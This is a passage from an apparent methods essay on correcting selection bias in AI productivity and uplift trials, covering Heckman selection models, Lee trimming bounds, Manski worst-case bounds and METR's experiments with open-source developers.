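Survey researchers have more experience with this approach, because people who don't answer a survey create a similar problem. These researchers can sometimes check the result against official records that cover everyone.

In a draft titled *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition*, DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006) argued that researchers should plan for missing participants by randomising how hard they try to reach them. Their example was Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods. Its survey team had in effect chosen 30% of participants at random for more intensive follow-up. The published version, *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition* (DiNardo, Matsudaira and colleagues, 2021), reports that the corrected estimates were close to those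 from complete administrative records and had narrower confidence intervals than worst-case bounds. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since the 2006 draft found that the missing answers had caused little bias.

Behaghel, Crépon and colleagues (2015), in *Please Call Again*, object that randomising effort wastes data, because researchers deliberately try less hard to reach some people. They instead measure reluctance by the number of phone calls it took to reach each person. If more people respond in one arm, the analyst drops that arm's most reluctant respondents, those who took the most calls, until the response rates match.

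They tested this on a French trial of intensive job counselling, in which only 57% of people answered the survey and the response rate was 13.7 points higher among those offered counselling. Official records for the whole sample showed that counselling raised the share of people leaving the unemployment register by 9.6 points, compared with 13.6 points among survey respondents. The correction lowered the survey estimate to between 10.1 and 12.7 points, closer to the official figure, but the standard errors were between 4 and 6 points, so chance alone could explain the original gap. The corrected estimate also applies only to people who would respond whether or not they were offered counselling, and counselling may have affected them differently from everyone else.

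An uplift trial could record how many reminders each participant needed before starting a task, but this count would be a poor measure of reluctance alone, because participants who start after more reminders also have less time left to finish.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) provides a harder test, using a survey of working conditions during the covid pandemic. The researchers randomised the payment offered for taking part and linked the answers to administrative records, which revealed large differences between the people who took part and those who didn't. They developed a model in which two unrecorded traits, rather than one, affect participation. Its estimates were narrower and closer to the truth than those of the other methods they tried. A model like this might suit uplift trials, where willingness to work for money and willingness to work without AI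 are plausibly separate traits.

### Whether payment changes the work

Paying people to take part is less likely to affect the outcome in a survey than in an uplift trial. When a survey asks whether someone has found a job, the outcome is settled before the researcher calls, and a gift card affects only whether the researcher learns it. In an uplift trial, the outcome depends on work the participant has yet to do, and someone who expects $100 may work harder than someone who expects nothing. The bonus would then affect the result directly, violating the exclusion restriction.

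Even a small effect of the bonus on effort can cause a large error. Suppose that in the scoring example the bonus also makes each person's work 2 points better, which raises the no-AI average with the bonus from 58.4 to 60.4. An analyst who assumes that the bonus affects only who attempts the task will conclude that less willing people do slightly better, and will estimate the no-AI average for everyone at 61.2 instead of 55.2. The correct average for the AI arm is 58.8, so AI appears to lower scores by 2.4 points when it actually raises them by 3.6. The 2-point improvement causes a 6-point error because the correction extends a small difference between two groups to everyone who didn't attempt the task. Comparing the groups with equal attempt rates is less sensitive to this problem. It gives an effect of 1.6 points, so the error is no larger than the 2-point improvement.

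The form of payment can reduce the problem. When the outcome is time taken, a higher hourly rate encourages participants to work slowly, and a flat fee for finishing encourages them to rush. A trial could instead keep the hourly rate the same for everyone and randomise a separate payment for starting the task. Participants would keep this payment however the work goes, though they might still feel obliged to try harder in return.

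Another option is to remove the difference in pay once people have decided whether to take a task. Researchers could offer some participants $20 and others $100 for a no-AI task, wait until each person has started, and then raise everyone's pay to $100. The original offers would affect who starts, but everyone would do the work for the same money. This would probably work only once per person, because a developer who submits forty tasks over several months would soon learn to expect the increase.

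Researchers can also overrule some of the choices. *Choosing Challenge* (Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song, 2025) is a registered trial in which people choose between a basic task and a longer or harder one, with and without an AI chatbot, at different levels of pay. The plan is to recruit 100 business students and about 800 to 1,100 laboratory participants. The computer gives participants the task they chose 75% of the time and the alternative 25% of the time. This produces results for tasks that people turned down, which a selection model would otherwise have to predict. The method suits short questions on a screen, but a professional programmer would be less likely to accept a random instruction to spend two days on a task they had turned down.

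### Paying developers to submit tasks

Randomised payment is more robust when it applies to submitting tasks, because developers submit them before they know whether they will have AI. Suppose that researchers copy each developer's backlog and randomly offer either a small or a large payment for each task submitted. They pay it whichever arm the task ends up in. At the small payment, developers submit 70% of their backlog, and AI saves an average of 1 hour per task. At the large payment they submit 85%, and the average saving is 1.4 hours. If the larger payment only adds tasks, the average saving s on the additional 15% satisfies

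$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.15s = 0.85 \times 1.4,$$

so s is about 3.3 hours. This would be direct evidence that developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most.

The calculation doesn't require a bell curve or a correction term, and it still works with some changes in effort. If the larger payment makes people finish every task half an hour sooner, with or without AI, the time AI saves stays the same. The calculation fails only if payment changes how much AI helps, for example by making people check its output more carefully.

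Its weakness is imprecision. An error of 0.1 hours in the 1.4-hour figure changes the estimate for the additional tasks by nearly 0.6 hours. It also gives no estimate for the 15% of tasks that developers still withhold, which may be the ones they most dread doing without AI. Researchers could pay more for those tasks, but a developer may want a very large payment to spend 20 hours on a task that takes two hours with AI.

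When researchers randomise payments by task, the payment for one task can also affect whether a developer submits another. A developer with limited time may submit a well-paid task in place of a poorly paid one. Paying each developer a single rate for all tasks avoids this, but the trial then needs more developers.

### Criticisms of the model and the replies

The most common criticism is that, without an instrument, the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the bell curve. The software will still produce an answer if the analyst has enough covariates, because λ is a curved function of them and the regression can use the curvature to estimate ρσ. Stata's manual entry for *heckman*, the standard command, warns that it would be "difficult for anyone to take such results seriously", since no theory supports the exact shape. Cook and colleagues add that researchers generally can't test the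 normality assumption without a valid instrument.

λ also falls almost linearly as the attempt rate rises from 30% to 70%, taking the values 1.16, 0.97, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.50 at steps of 10 points. If the same covariates appear in both equations, λ is therefore nearly a linear combination of covariates already in the regression. This is called *collinearity*, and it makes the estimates very imprecise.

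Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies of the method and advised analysts to check for collinearity before choosing an estimator. If collinearity is not a problem, maximum likelihood works best, and the two-step procedure also gives reasonable results. If it is, ordinary regression on the selected sample is the most robust of the simple methods. For an uplift trial, that means going back to comparing the people who attempted the task, which is the comparison the model was supposed to improve.

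Small samples make the problem worse, and many uplift trials are about the size of two examples in Stata's manual. The first is an artificial data set of 150 observations, 63 of them with outcomes, in which the estimated correlation reaches 1 and the results are unusable. The process that generated the data satisfied every assumption of the model, so chance alone can cause this failure. The second example, for yes-or-no outcomes, uses 95 households and gives an estimated correlation of −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.999 to 0.96. That interval covers nearly every possible value, even though the example includes a variable that appears only in the selection equation.

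Some of the method's bad reputation comes from careless use. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology*, found that researchers tended to apply it without thinking much about why their samples were selective. Analysts who need an instrument may also be tempted to drop a variable from the outcome equation and claim that it affects only selection. Cook and colleagues warn that this can give worse results than making no correction.

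Defenders reply that most of these problems arise when there is no valid instrument. Cook and colleagues report that, with one, simulations commonly find that the model does surprisingly well even when the errors aren't normal. A trial that randomises payment can also test some of the assumptions. The model implies that the attempters' average score is a straight-line function of λ. Testing this takes at least three payment levels, because two points always fit a straight line. DiNardo and colleagues developed formal tests based on this idea. If the averages for $0, $50 and $100 don't fall on a line, the errors may not be normal, or payment may be changing effort. The test can miss an effect on effort that happens to increase in step with the change in λ.

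Analysts who don't use the model still face its main difficulty. If they compare only the attempters and present the result as the effect AI would have if everyone attempted, they are assuming that willingness is unrelated to performance, or that the corrections in the two arms happen to cancel. In example A, that assumption gives an estimate of +5 points, which the data support no better than −1 or +7.

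## The case for reporting a range instead of one number

A researcher can publish a single figure for example A only by choosing an assumption. They could instead start with the full range of effects consistent with the counts and show how it narrows as each assumption is added, so that readers can use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for this approach since the 1990s. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) adds that people with different views can agree on conclusions that need only weak assumptions. Strong assumptions tend to produce what Manski calls "dueling certitudes". For instance,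 if two teams analysed the same counts from example A with correlations of −0.5 and +0.5, one would report that AI slightly lowers success and the other that it raises success by 7 points.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the question is how much AI would help if everyone attempted the task. In the no-AI arm of example A, ten people succeeded and 60 never tried. If all 60 would have failed, the success rate is 10%, and if all 60 would have succeeded, it is 70%. In the AI arm, 18 succeeded and 40 never tried, so the rate lies between 18% and 58%. The effect of AI therefore lies between −52 points (18 − 70) and +48 points (58 − 10).

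These are *worst-case bounds*, which Manski and Joel Horowitz worked out in 2000 for experiments with missing data. In general, let a<sub>z</sub> be the share of an arm that attempts the task, m<sub>z</sub> the attempters' average result, and L and U the lowest and highest possible results. The average if everyone attempted lies between

$$a_z m_z + (1-a_z)L \quad\text{and}\quad a_z m_z + (1-a_z)U.$$

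The width of the range for the effect is the sum of the two arms' shares of skippers, multiplied by U − L. In example A, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the range is 100 points wide. When the shares add up to 100% or more, the range includes zero whatever the results are, so researchers can tell from the attempt rates alone that they will need further assumptions.

A bigger trial wouldn't narrow the range, which would still be −52 to +48 with 100,000 people per arm and the same proportions. Chance is a separate source of uncertainty that would add about ten points at each end with 100 people per arm.

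The method also requires an outcome with a lowest and highest possible value. It works when the outcome is success or failure, but not when it is hours spent, because a skipped task might have taken 5 hours or 500.

### Trimming bounds

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, introduced a method that needs no such limits. It bounds the effect on always-attempters and assumes monotonicity. In example A it works like this:

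1. Compare the attempt rates, which are 60% with AI and 40% without. If AI deters nobody, AI-only attempters make up (0.60 − 0.40)/0.60, or one third, of the AI arm's attempters.
2. Rank the AI arm's 60 attempters by result.
3. Remove the worst third, as if the people AI drew in had done worst. That takes out 20 of the 42 failures and leaves 18 successes among 40 people, or 45%.
4. Put them back and remove the best third instead. That takes out all 18 successes and two failures, and leaves no successes among 40 people.
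5. Subtract the no-AI attempters' 25% from each figure.

The result is −25 to +20 points, the same range as in the earlier calculation for always-attempters. Lee proved that such bounds are *sharp*, meaning no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. If more people had attempted the task without AI than with it, the analyst would trim the no-AI arm instead.

The same steps work when the outcome is time taken. Suppose six developers per arm face a task. Without AI, four attempt it and average 5 hours. With AI, all six do, taking 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 hours. The trimming share is again one third, or two of the six. Dropping the two slowest gives the AI arm an average of 2.5 hours, and dropping the two fastest instead gives 5.25. For the developers who would have attempted the task without AI, AI therefore saves at most 2.5 hours on average and adds at most a quarter of an hour.

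Monotonicity is essential in example A. Without it, the 40% who would attempt the task without AI and the 60% who would attempt it with AI could be entirely different people, leaving no always-attempters to measure. The 2008 manuscript of Lee's paper explains that trimming without monotonicity yields a range only when the two attempt rates add up to more than 100%.

The range is narrower than −52 to +48 partly because the question is narrower. Manski, like Pearl, objects to replacing the quantity of interest with one that is easier to estimate.

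### Job Corps

Lee developed the method to study Job Corps, an American programme that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 about eight months of residential education and job training. A lottery decided which applicants could enrol. Four years later, the people offered a place were earning more, possibly because more of them had jobs, not because training had raised their wages. As in Heckman's study, only people in work have wages.

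In week 208, about 61% of the people offered a place were working, compared with 57% of the others. Lee therefore trimmed 6.8% of the wages in the group offered a place and found an effect between −1.9% and +9.3%. Worst-case bounds had put it between −75% and +80%, even though he capped the possible wages at $2.46 and $15.96 an hour. (All these percentages are differences in logarithms, which is a rough approximation for the larger ones.)

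A range that includes zero can still support a useful conclusion. People in the programme had lost roughly 0.72 of a year of work experience. With wages growing about 8% a year, that should have lowered their hourly pay by 5.8%. Even the bottom of Lee's range is well above -5.8%, so the training probably made up for at least part of the loss.

At week 90, the range was only 4.2% to 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no wage to record. It was this narrow because almost the same proportion was working in each group. Under monotonicity, the width depends on the gap in employment between the groups, not on how many people are out of work.

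The result for week 90 therefore depends heavily on monotonicity. The programme lowered employment in the first half of the four years, while many participants were still training, and raised it in the second half. Near the point where the effect reversed, the programme could have been helping some people into jobs while keeping others in education. Lee checked for this by comparing the pre-lottery characteristics of workers in the two groups, and found no significant differences. The check is useful, but it can detect a problem only if the people who gained jobs differ from the people who lost them in some recorded way.

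### The Active Site attendance subgroup

Uplift trials have the same problem. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the gap in cell culture was 13.6 points among everyone assigned (P = 0.059) and 17.2 points among the 128 people who met the attendance rule (P = 0.025). The first result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second passes it, which makes the second tempting to quote.

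| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 76 | 77 |
| Met the attendance rule | 64 (84.2%) | 64 (83.1%) |
| Met the rule and succeeded | 40 (62.5%) | 51 (79.7%) |

With 64 people left in each arm, the comparison looks fair. Suppose first that AI could affect attendance in one direction only. Since slightly fewer people stayed in the AI arm, AI must have caused a few to drop out and encouraged nobody to stay. The internet arm then contains a few people who would have left if they had been given AI. Their share of its 64 stayers is 1 − 83.1/84.2, or 1.3%, which is 0.83 of a person. Removing that fraction of a person from the failures, and then from the successes, gives

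$$\frac{51}{64}-\frac{40}{63.17} = +16.4 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{51}{64}-\frac{39.17}{63.17} = +17.7 \text{ points}.$$

Now drop the assumption. In the AI arm, 13 of 77 people (16.9%) didn't meet the rule, so up to 16.9% of people might stay without AI but leave with it. That could be 12.83 of the internet arm's stayers. In the internet arm, 12 of 76 (15.8%) didn't meet it, so up to 12.16 of the AI arm's stayers might be people who would have left without AI. Both arms need trimming. The lowest effect removes successes from the AI arm and failures from the internet arm, and the highest does the reverse:

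$$\frac{51-12.16}{51.84}-\frac{40}{51.17} \approx -3 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{51}{51.84}-\frac{40-12.83}{51.17} \approx +45 \text{ points}.$$

The range is 48 points wide even though the retention rates differ by only about one point. About the same number of people stayed in each arm, but they may not have been the same kinds of people. With AI, a dozen novices might have stayed who would otherwise have given up, while a dozen other people might have left because they got tired of following bad instructions.

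Hong and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups of stayers in age, prior biology experience, confidence or perfectionism. That is mildly reassuring, but prior biology experience had almost no relationship with success at cell culture, so similar experience is only weak evidence that the stayers were equally capable.

The attendance rule also admitted anyone who completed all five tasks early, so success could get a person into the subgroup. Very few people can have entered this way. The 128 people attended an average of 38.9 of the 39 sessions, so they missed about 13 sessions in total, and anyone admitted for finishing early must have missed at least five.

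None of these ranges accounts for sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the untrimmed 17.2 points runs from 1.5 to 31.8, so "+16.4 to +17.7" looks far more precise than it is. The trimming share is also an estimate. With so few people, the true gap in retention could plausibly be about 12 points larger or smaller than observed, and AI may have raised attendance instead of lowering it. If the right share to trim from the internet arm were 12% instead of 1.3%, the range would be about +9 to +22.

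Lee found that uncertainty about how much to trim was the largest source of error in one of his Job Corps bounds. He also warned that the usual confidence intervals can be unreliable when the retention rates are nearly equal, and suggested reporting the untrimmed result as well.

Active Site's attendance subgroup is unnecessary for most purposes. The trial recorded success or failure for everyone it assigned, so the 13.6-point difference can be calculated without trimming the sample.

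### Narrowing the range

Information collected before assignment can narrow a range without another assumption about how well people would have done. In the earlier breakdown of example A into experienced people and beginners, AI drew in only five experienced people, so at most five of the experienced attempters' 14 successes can be theirs. Trimming each group separately gives:

| | Removed from the AI arm | Always-attempters' successes with AI |
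|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 5 of 35 | 9 to 14 out of 30 |
| Beginners | 15 of 25 | 0 to 4 out of 10 |
| Everyone | 20 of 60 | 9 to 18 out of 40 |

The always-attempters' success rate with AI is now between 22.5% and 45%, and the effect is between −2.5 and +20 points instead of −25 and +20. The range usually narrows less with real data. When Lee divided the Job Corps sample into five groups by predicted wage, it narrowed by only about 11%.

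*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) tries to narrow the range by using machine learning to pick the participant characteristics that best predict results in data the model hasn't seen. If those characteristics predicted the outcome perfectly, the range would shrink to a single number. The method also lets the direction of selection vary between kinds of people. If AI encouraged beginners to attempt a task but discouraged experts, the analyst would trim the AI arm for beginners and the no-AI arm for experts.

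*Debiased Machine Learning of Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Other Causal Parameters* (2023) extends the approach to yes-or-no outcomes, where a simple cutoff fails because many results tie. In example A, removing everyone at the bottom of the ranking would exclude all 42 failures instead of 20.

*Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) covers treatments that come in different amounts, such as hours of training. An uplift trial could use this method after randomising how much AI each participant may use. Active Site's participants chose their own level of use, which would add a second selection problem.

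Most uplift trials are too small for the analyst to use many participant characteristics, so it matters which ones researchers record. In the Active Site trial, the best predictor of success at cell culture was a test of non-verbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly double the odds of success. But participants took the test at the end of the study, and the analyst would also need scores from those who had left to work out how much to trim at each score level. Giving the test on the first day would have solved this.

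Researchers can also narrow the range by assuming that skippers would have succeeded no more often than the people in their own arm who tried. If everyone had attempted the task, the success rate would then be 10% to 25% without AI and 18% to 30% with it, which puts the effect between −7 and +20 percentage points instead of between −52 and +48. Like Zhang and Rubin's assumption, this one is doubtful when capable people skip a task because it is dull. Assuming that AI never makes anyone do worse would raise the lower end to zero, but the trial is meant in part to test whether that is true.

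The surest way to narrow the range is to collect more outcomes. Suppose the researchers pick some of the skippers at random and pay them enough that 80% of those picked do the task. The trial then lacks results for only 12% of the no-AI arm and 8% of the AI arm, and the range narrows from 100 points to 20. As with any bonus, the payment must not change how well people work.

### Tipping-point analysis

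A *tipping-point analysis* starts from the conclusion and works out what would have to be true to overturn it. Let u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>0</sub> be the success rates that the skippers in the AI and no-AI arms would have had. In example A, the effect if everyone attempted is

$$0.08 + 0.40\,u_1 - 0.60\,u_0,$$

which is zero at these combinations:

| Skippers' success with AI | Skippers' success without AI at which the effect disappears |
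|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 53% |

The third row is probably the easiest to judge. If people who skipped the task in the AI arm would have succeeded 30% of the time, like those who attempted it, then AI helps on average unless skippers in the no-AI arm would have succeeded more than a third of the time. Only a quarter of those who attempted it without AI succeeded. Someone who knows the task can say whether the no-AI skippers were likely to do better than that, which is easier than guessing the correlation between two unrecorded traits.

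In the Active Site subgroup, the lower end of the range is −3 only if there was nobody who would have left regardless of arm. Some people surely would have, because of illness or a summer job. If 8% of people (about half the leavers) would have left either way, the range is +8 to +30. The lower end reaches zero only if fewer than about 2% of people, or fewer than two per arm, would have left either way. So selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap among the stayers, though chance still might.

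### Deciding from a range

Many researchers dislike ranges. Manski says this is because scientists reward striking findings and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. A better objection is that a manager who asks whether to buy AI tools learns almost nothing from the answer "between −52 and +48 points."

That accurately describes what example A shows about an employer who makes everyone do the task. A single figure of +5 would be easier to use, but the manager would be relying on the analyst's assumption, probably without knowing it. A range is also more useful when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a security agency would act only if AI added at least 25 points among people who would attempt a task anyway. If the agency accepts monotonicity, a range of −25 to +20 is enough for it to decide against acting. With a threshold of 10 points, the same range shows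 that the trial hasn't settled the matter.

When a range doesn't settle the decision, Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. If the manager gives AI to everyone, the largest regret is 52 points, and if nobody gets it, 48. If a share d of the staff gets AI, the regret is at most 52d points if AI does harm and 48(1 − d) if it helps. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at a d of 48%, where the largest regret is about 25 points. With the narrower range of −7 to +20, the share rises to 74% and the largest regret falls to about 5 points.

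The answer depends on the decision rule as well as the range. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case, would give AI to everyone, because success could be as low as 10% without AI but no lower than 18% with it. Splitting the staff is also practical for an employer, who learns more by assigning AI at random. A developer deciding whether to release a model to the public doesn't have this option, because it can't limit the release to half of the world's attackers.

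Whichever rule they use, decision makers shouldn't treat the middle of a range as the best guess. The midpoint of −52 to +48 is −2, but the counts in example A give no reason to favour −2 over +30. In a confidence interval, by contrast, values near the centre usually fit the data better than values near the ends. Researchers who report both a range and a confidence interval should label each one, or readers will mistake −2 for an estimate that AI does slight harm.

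## Whether tasks are dropped before or after AI access is assigned

Every range calculated for example A starts from a count of the people who skipped the task. Researchers usually have no such count of withheld tasks, and this is the first point on which the five approaches differ. METR's two trials with programmers lost tasks both before and after AI access was randomly assigned.

### The early-2025 trial

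*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* covers 16 developers who completed 246 tasks, mostly on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

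The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The trial's method is still worth studying because METR recorded the tasks that dropped out.

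METR's sign convention can confuse readers. It reports the change in time,

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. At −50%, a task takes half as long. METR calls negative values "speedup", which it admits is a mild abuse of language, because speed is a rate. Someone who takes half the time is working twice as fast, a 100% increase in speed. A saving in time can never exceed 100%, while an increase in speed has no limit. The savings below are all percentages of time.

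To estimate S, METR used the regression

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon, \qquad S = e^{\beta}-1,$$

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including F corrects for one arm happening to get longer tasks. The correction mattered here. The raw averages made AI look 34% slower, partly because the tasks in the AI arm had longer forecasts, at 116 minutes against 106.

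Developers had promised to finish every task, whichever arm it was assigned to. They never got to seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks, and they deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard (11 of the 24). In total, they left about 13% of tasks unfinished after assignment.

METR asked the developers about the 24 uncompleted tasks, reviewed each one, and concluded that the assigned arm had not affected whether they were completed. Among developers who completed all their tasks, AI-allowed tasks still took 21% longer. This second check is weaker than it looks because it selects developers by what they did after learning their assignments.

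The counts leave some room for doubt. Developers finished 136 tasks with AI and only 110 without, and METR's discussion of the 24 doesn't divide them by arm. If all 24 had been no-AI tasks, the coin flips would have produced 142 AI tasks and 141 no-AI tasks, close to the even split one would expect. The shorter forecasts in the no-AI arm are also consistent with tasks having been dropped mainly from that arm. But neither imbalance is statistically significant, and chance could easily have produced both.

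In the worst case, all 24 tasks were in the no-AI arm, and 31 of that arm's 141 tasks are missing. For the slowdown to disappear, those 31 would have had to take about 2.2 times as long as finished no-AI tasks with the same forecast. Some might have, since developers gave up on several as too hard. It is less likely that they all came from one arm and took that much longer, so dropped tasks probably don't explain the slowdown, though they could have enlarged it.

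Less is known about what developers kept off their lists. METR asked them to prefer tasks of two hours or less and to split up longer ones, and one developer described the tasks as "sampled from the small end". During recruitment, no developer objected to losing access to AI, but after the trial one said they would be unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to do half their work without it.

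### The trial that began in August 2025

That objection had become common by the second trial. METR recruited 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by −4% (−15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but the confidence intervals also include a slowdown.

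AI appears to have gone from slowing the returning developers down by 19% to saving them 18% of their time. But only ten of the original 16 came back, and those ten all agreed to do half their tasks without AI again. One developer from the first trial, when asked to return, replied "I'm torn", because they wanted to help with the research but also liked using AI.

METR lists several problems with the data, some arising before AI access is randomly assigned and others after. Before assignment, some developers refused to join, and 30% to 50% held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. METR attributes most of this to developers' higher expectations of AI, and some of it to the cut in pay.

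After AI access was assigned, one developer completed none of the no-AI tasks, and others were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between AI and no-AI tasks, for example in how many tests they wrote.

Task time had become hard to measure because developers who use coding agents (AI systems that carry out a programming task with little supervision) often do something unrelated while the agent works. Suppose an agent runs for three hours and needs one hour of the developer's attention. Neither three hours nor one hour is obviously the wrong time to report, but reporting three makes AI look three times slower.

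METR concluded that the trial did not reliably measure how much AI was helping. It also concluded that the estimate was probably too low, a stronger claim that needs closer examination.

### Example B

Example B is an invented backlog of 100 tasks, each of which would take the same time by hand. AI shortens 70 of them by 5% and the other 30 by 60%. The average saving is

$$0.70 \times 5\% + 0.30 \times 60\% = 21.5\%.$$

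The developers know roughly which tasks AI is good at, and they withhold 24 of the 30. They submit the remaining 76 tasks, and a coin flip sends about half to each arm. Apart from chance, the trial's estimate is

$$\frac{70 \times 5\% + 6 \times 60\%}{76} = 9.3\%.$$

The randomisation has worked perfectly. Each arm has about 35 ordinary tasks and three on which AI saves a lot of time. The 9.3% figure is correct for the 76 tasks, but it is less than half the correct figure for all 100.

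A regression on the logarithm of task completion time, like METR's, gives more weight to large proportional savings. It would estimate a saving of about 11% for the submitted tasks and 27% for the whole backlog, so the shortfall is just as serious.

Trimming bounds don't help, because developers finish every task in both arms, so neither arm has extra tasks to trim. The lower and upper bounds are both 9.3%, and an analyst who didn't know about the withheld tasks might wrongly conclude that the trial had unusually little selection bias.

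The outcome is different if developers submit all 100 tasks and abandon the same kind of task only after it is assigned to the no-AI arm. Each arm starts with 35 ordinary tasks and 15 on which AI saves a lot of time, and developers abandon 12 of the 15 in the no-AI arm.

| | Withheld before the coin flip | Abandoned after it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in the AI arm | 38 of 38 | 50 of 50 |
| Finished in the no-AI arm | 38 of 38 | 38 of 50 |
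| Saving when comparing finished tasks | 9.3% | 21.5% |
| Range from trimming | 9.3% to 9.3% | 9.3% to 26.7% |

This time the analyst can see that something is wrong, because developers completed 50 tasks in the AI arm and 38 in the other. Trimming the 12 extra tasks from the AI arm gives a range that includes 9.3%, the true saving on tasks that developers would finish in either arm.

The 21.5% in the table is right for the whole backlog only because every task takes equally long by hand. If the tasks that AI shortens most took twice as long as the others by hand, comparing finished tasks would give a saving of 16%, while the true saving in total time would be 30%. Dropping tasks after assignment can therefore mislead as badly as withholding them beforehand, but the researcher has a list of the dropped tasks and can use it to address the problem.

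The five approaches treat example B differently. A researcher who draws tasks at random from the backlog gets 21.5%, provided that developers do the tasks drawn. One who starts from estimands can accept 9.3% as correct if the stated population is "tasks that these developers chose to submit". Principal stratification also gives 9.3%, because developers would finish every submitted task in either arm, and a task that never entered the trial belongs to no stratum the analyst can study. A selection model requires a record of the withheld tasks and something like randomised payment for submitting them. To calculate bounds, a researcher needs to know only how many tasks are missing and how good or bad AI could be at them.

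### Bounds for withheld tasks

Suppose the researchers copied the backlog in advance and know that developers withheld 24 of the 100 tasks. If AI's average saving on those 24 is g, the saving over the whole backlog is

$$0.76 \times 9.3\% + 0.24\,g = 7.1\% + 0.24\,g.$$

If g could be anything from 0% to 90%, the average lies between 7.1% and 28.7%. This range contains the true average, 21.5%. Its width, 21.6 points, is the withheld share multiplied by the 90 points over which g can vary. Adding more tasks or developers won't narrow the range, but persuading developers to submit 12 of the 24 withheld tasks would halve it.

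Both limits on g are assumptions. The upper limit matches the 90% saving for the developer who avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The lower limit assumes that AI would not slow down the withheld tasks on average. This could be wrong even though developers were eager to do those tasks with AI, because developers in the first trial were also wrongly confident that AI was saving them time. If AI could add 19% to the time the withheld tasks take, the bottom of the range would fall from 7.1% to 2.5%, and it could fall further because there is no limit to how much longer a task can take.

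The withheld share also has to be measured as a share of working time. In example B, all tasks take equally long, so 24% of the tasks is 24% of the work. If the withheld tasks took twice as long without AI as the others, they would make up 39% of the work, and the range would be 5.7% to 40.6%. The developers in METR's second trial who dreaded 20-hour tasks may well have withheld a larger share of their hours than of their tasks.

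Nobody can calculate this range for METR's second trial, because nobody counted the withheld tasks. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of *developers* who withheld any tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a fifth of their work, only 8% of the work would be missing. For the new developers, a 4% time saving on submitted tasks would then become a saving of 3.7% to 10.9% on all tasks, before allowing for chance. METR says that selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

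### When the estimate is a lower bound

Becker and colleagues write that their estimate is likely to be a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. Let w be the withheld share of the work, g<sub>w</sub> the average saving on withheld tasks and g<sub>s</sub> the average saving on submitted ones. The trial's shortfall is then

$$w\,(g_w - g_s).$$

So the claim is correct, apart from chance, if AI saves more on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. Developers don't need to know how much AI helps for this to be true, since they can be far too optimistic about every task and still rank them roughly correctly.

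The first trial has some evidence that developers can predict which tasks AI will help with most. On average, they wrongly expected AI to save time, but it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings, of a third or more. The slowdown shrank steadily as the predicted saving rose. If developers had withheld the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, the trial would have overstated the slowdown.

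*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial to look for the same pattern. TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of the time per task across the whole public data set, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers made these predictions before the coin flip, so its result couldn't have influenced them.

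This weakly supports METR's claim. TFD focused on estimation and left uncertainty aside, so the 7-point gap has no margin of error. TFD also tried other ways of dividing the tasks, one of which gave odd results, and chose a cutoff that tended to make the gap larger. The cutoff is in minutes saved, so it partly separates long tasks from short ones. A ten-hour task with an expected saving of 10% passes, but a one-hour task with an expected saving of 70% doesn't. METR grouped tasks in the first trial by percentage saved, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

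TFD's 12% comes from tasks that developers were willing to submit despite expecting AI to help a lot, and the tasks they withheld may be different. In example B, the six submitted tasks with large savings are just like the 24 withheld, so an analyst who knew the backlog held 30 such tasks could give the six more weight and recover 21.5%. But in a real trial, the six might be the tasks that are least painful to do by hand.

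### How far below the truth it could be

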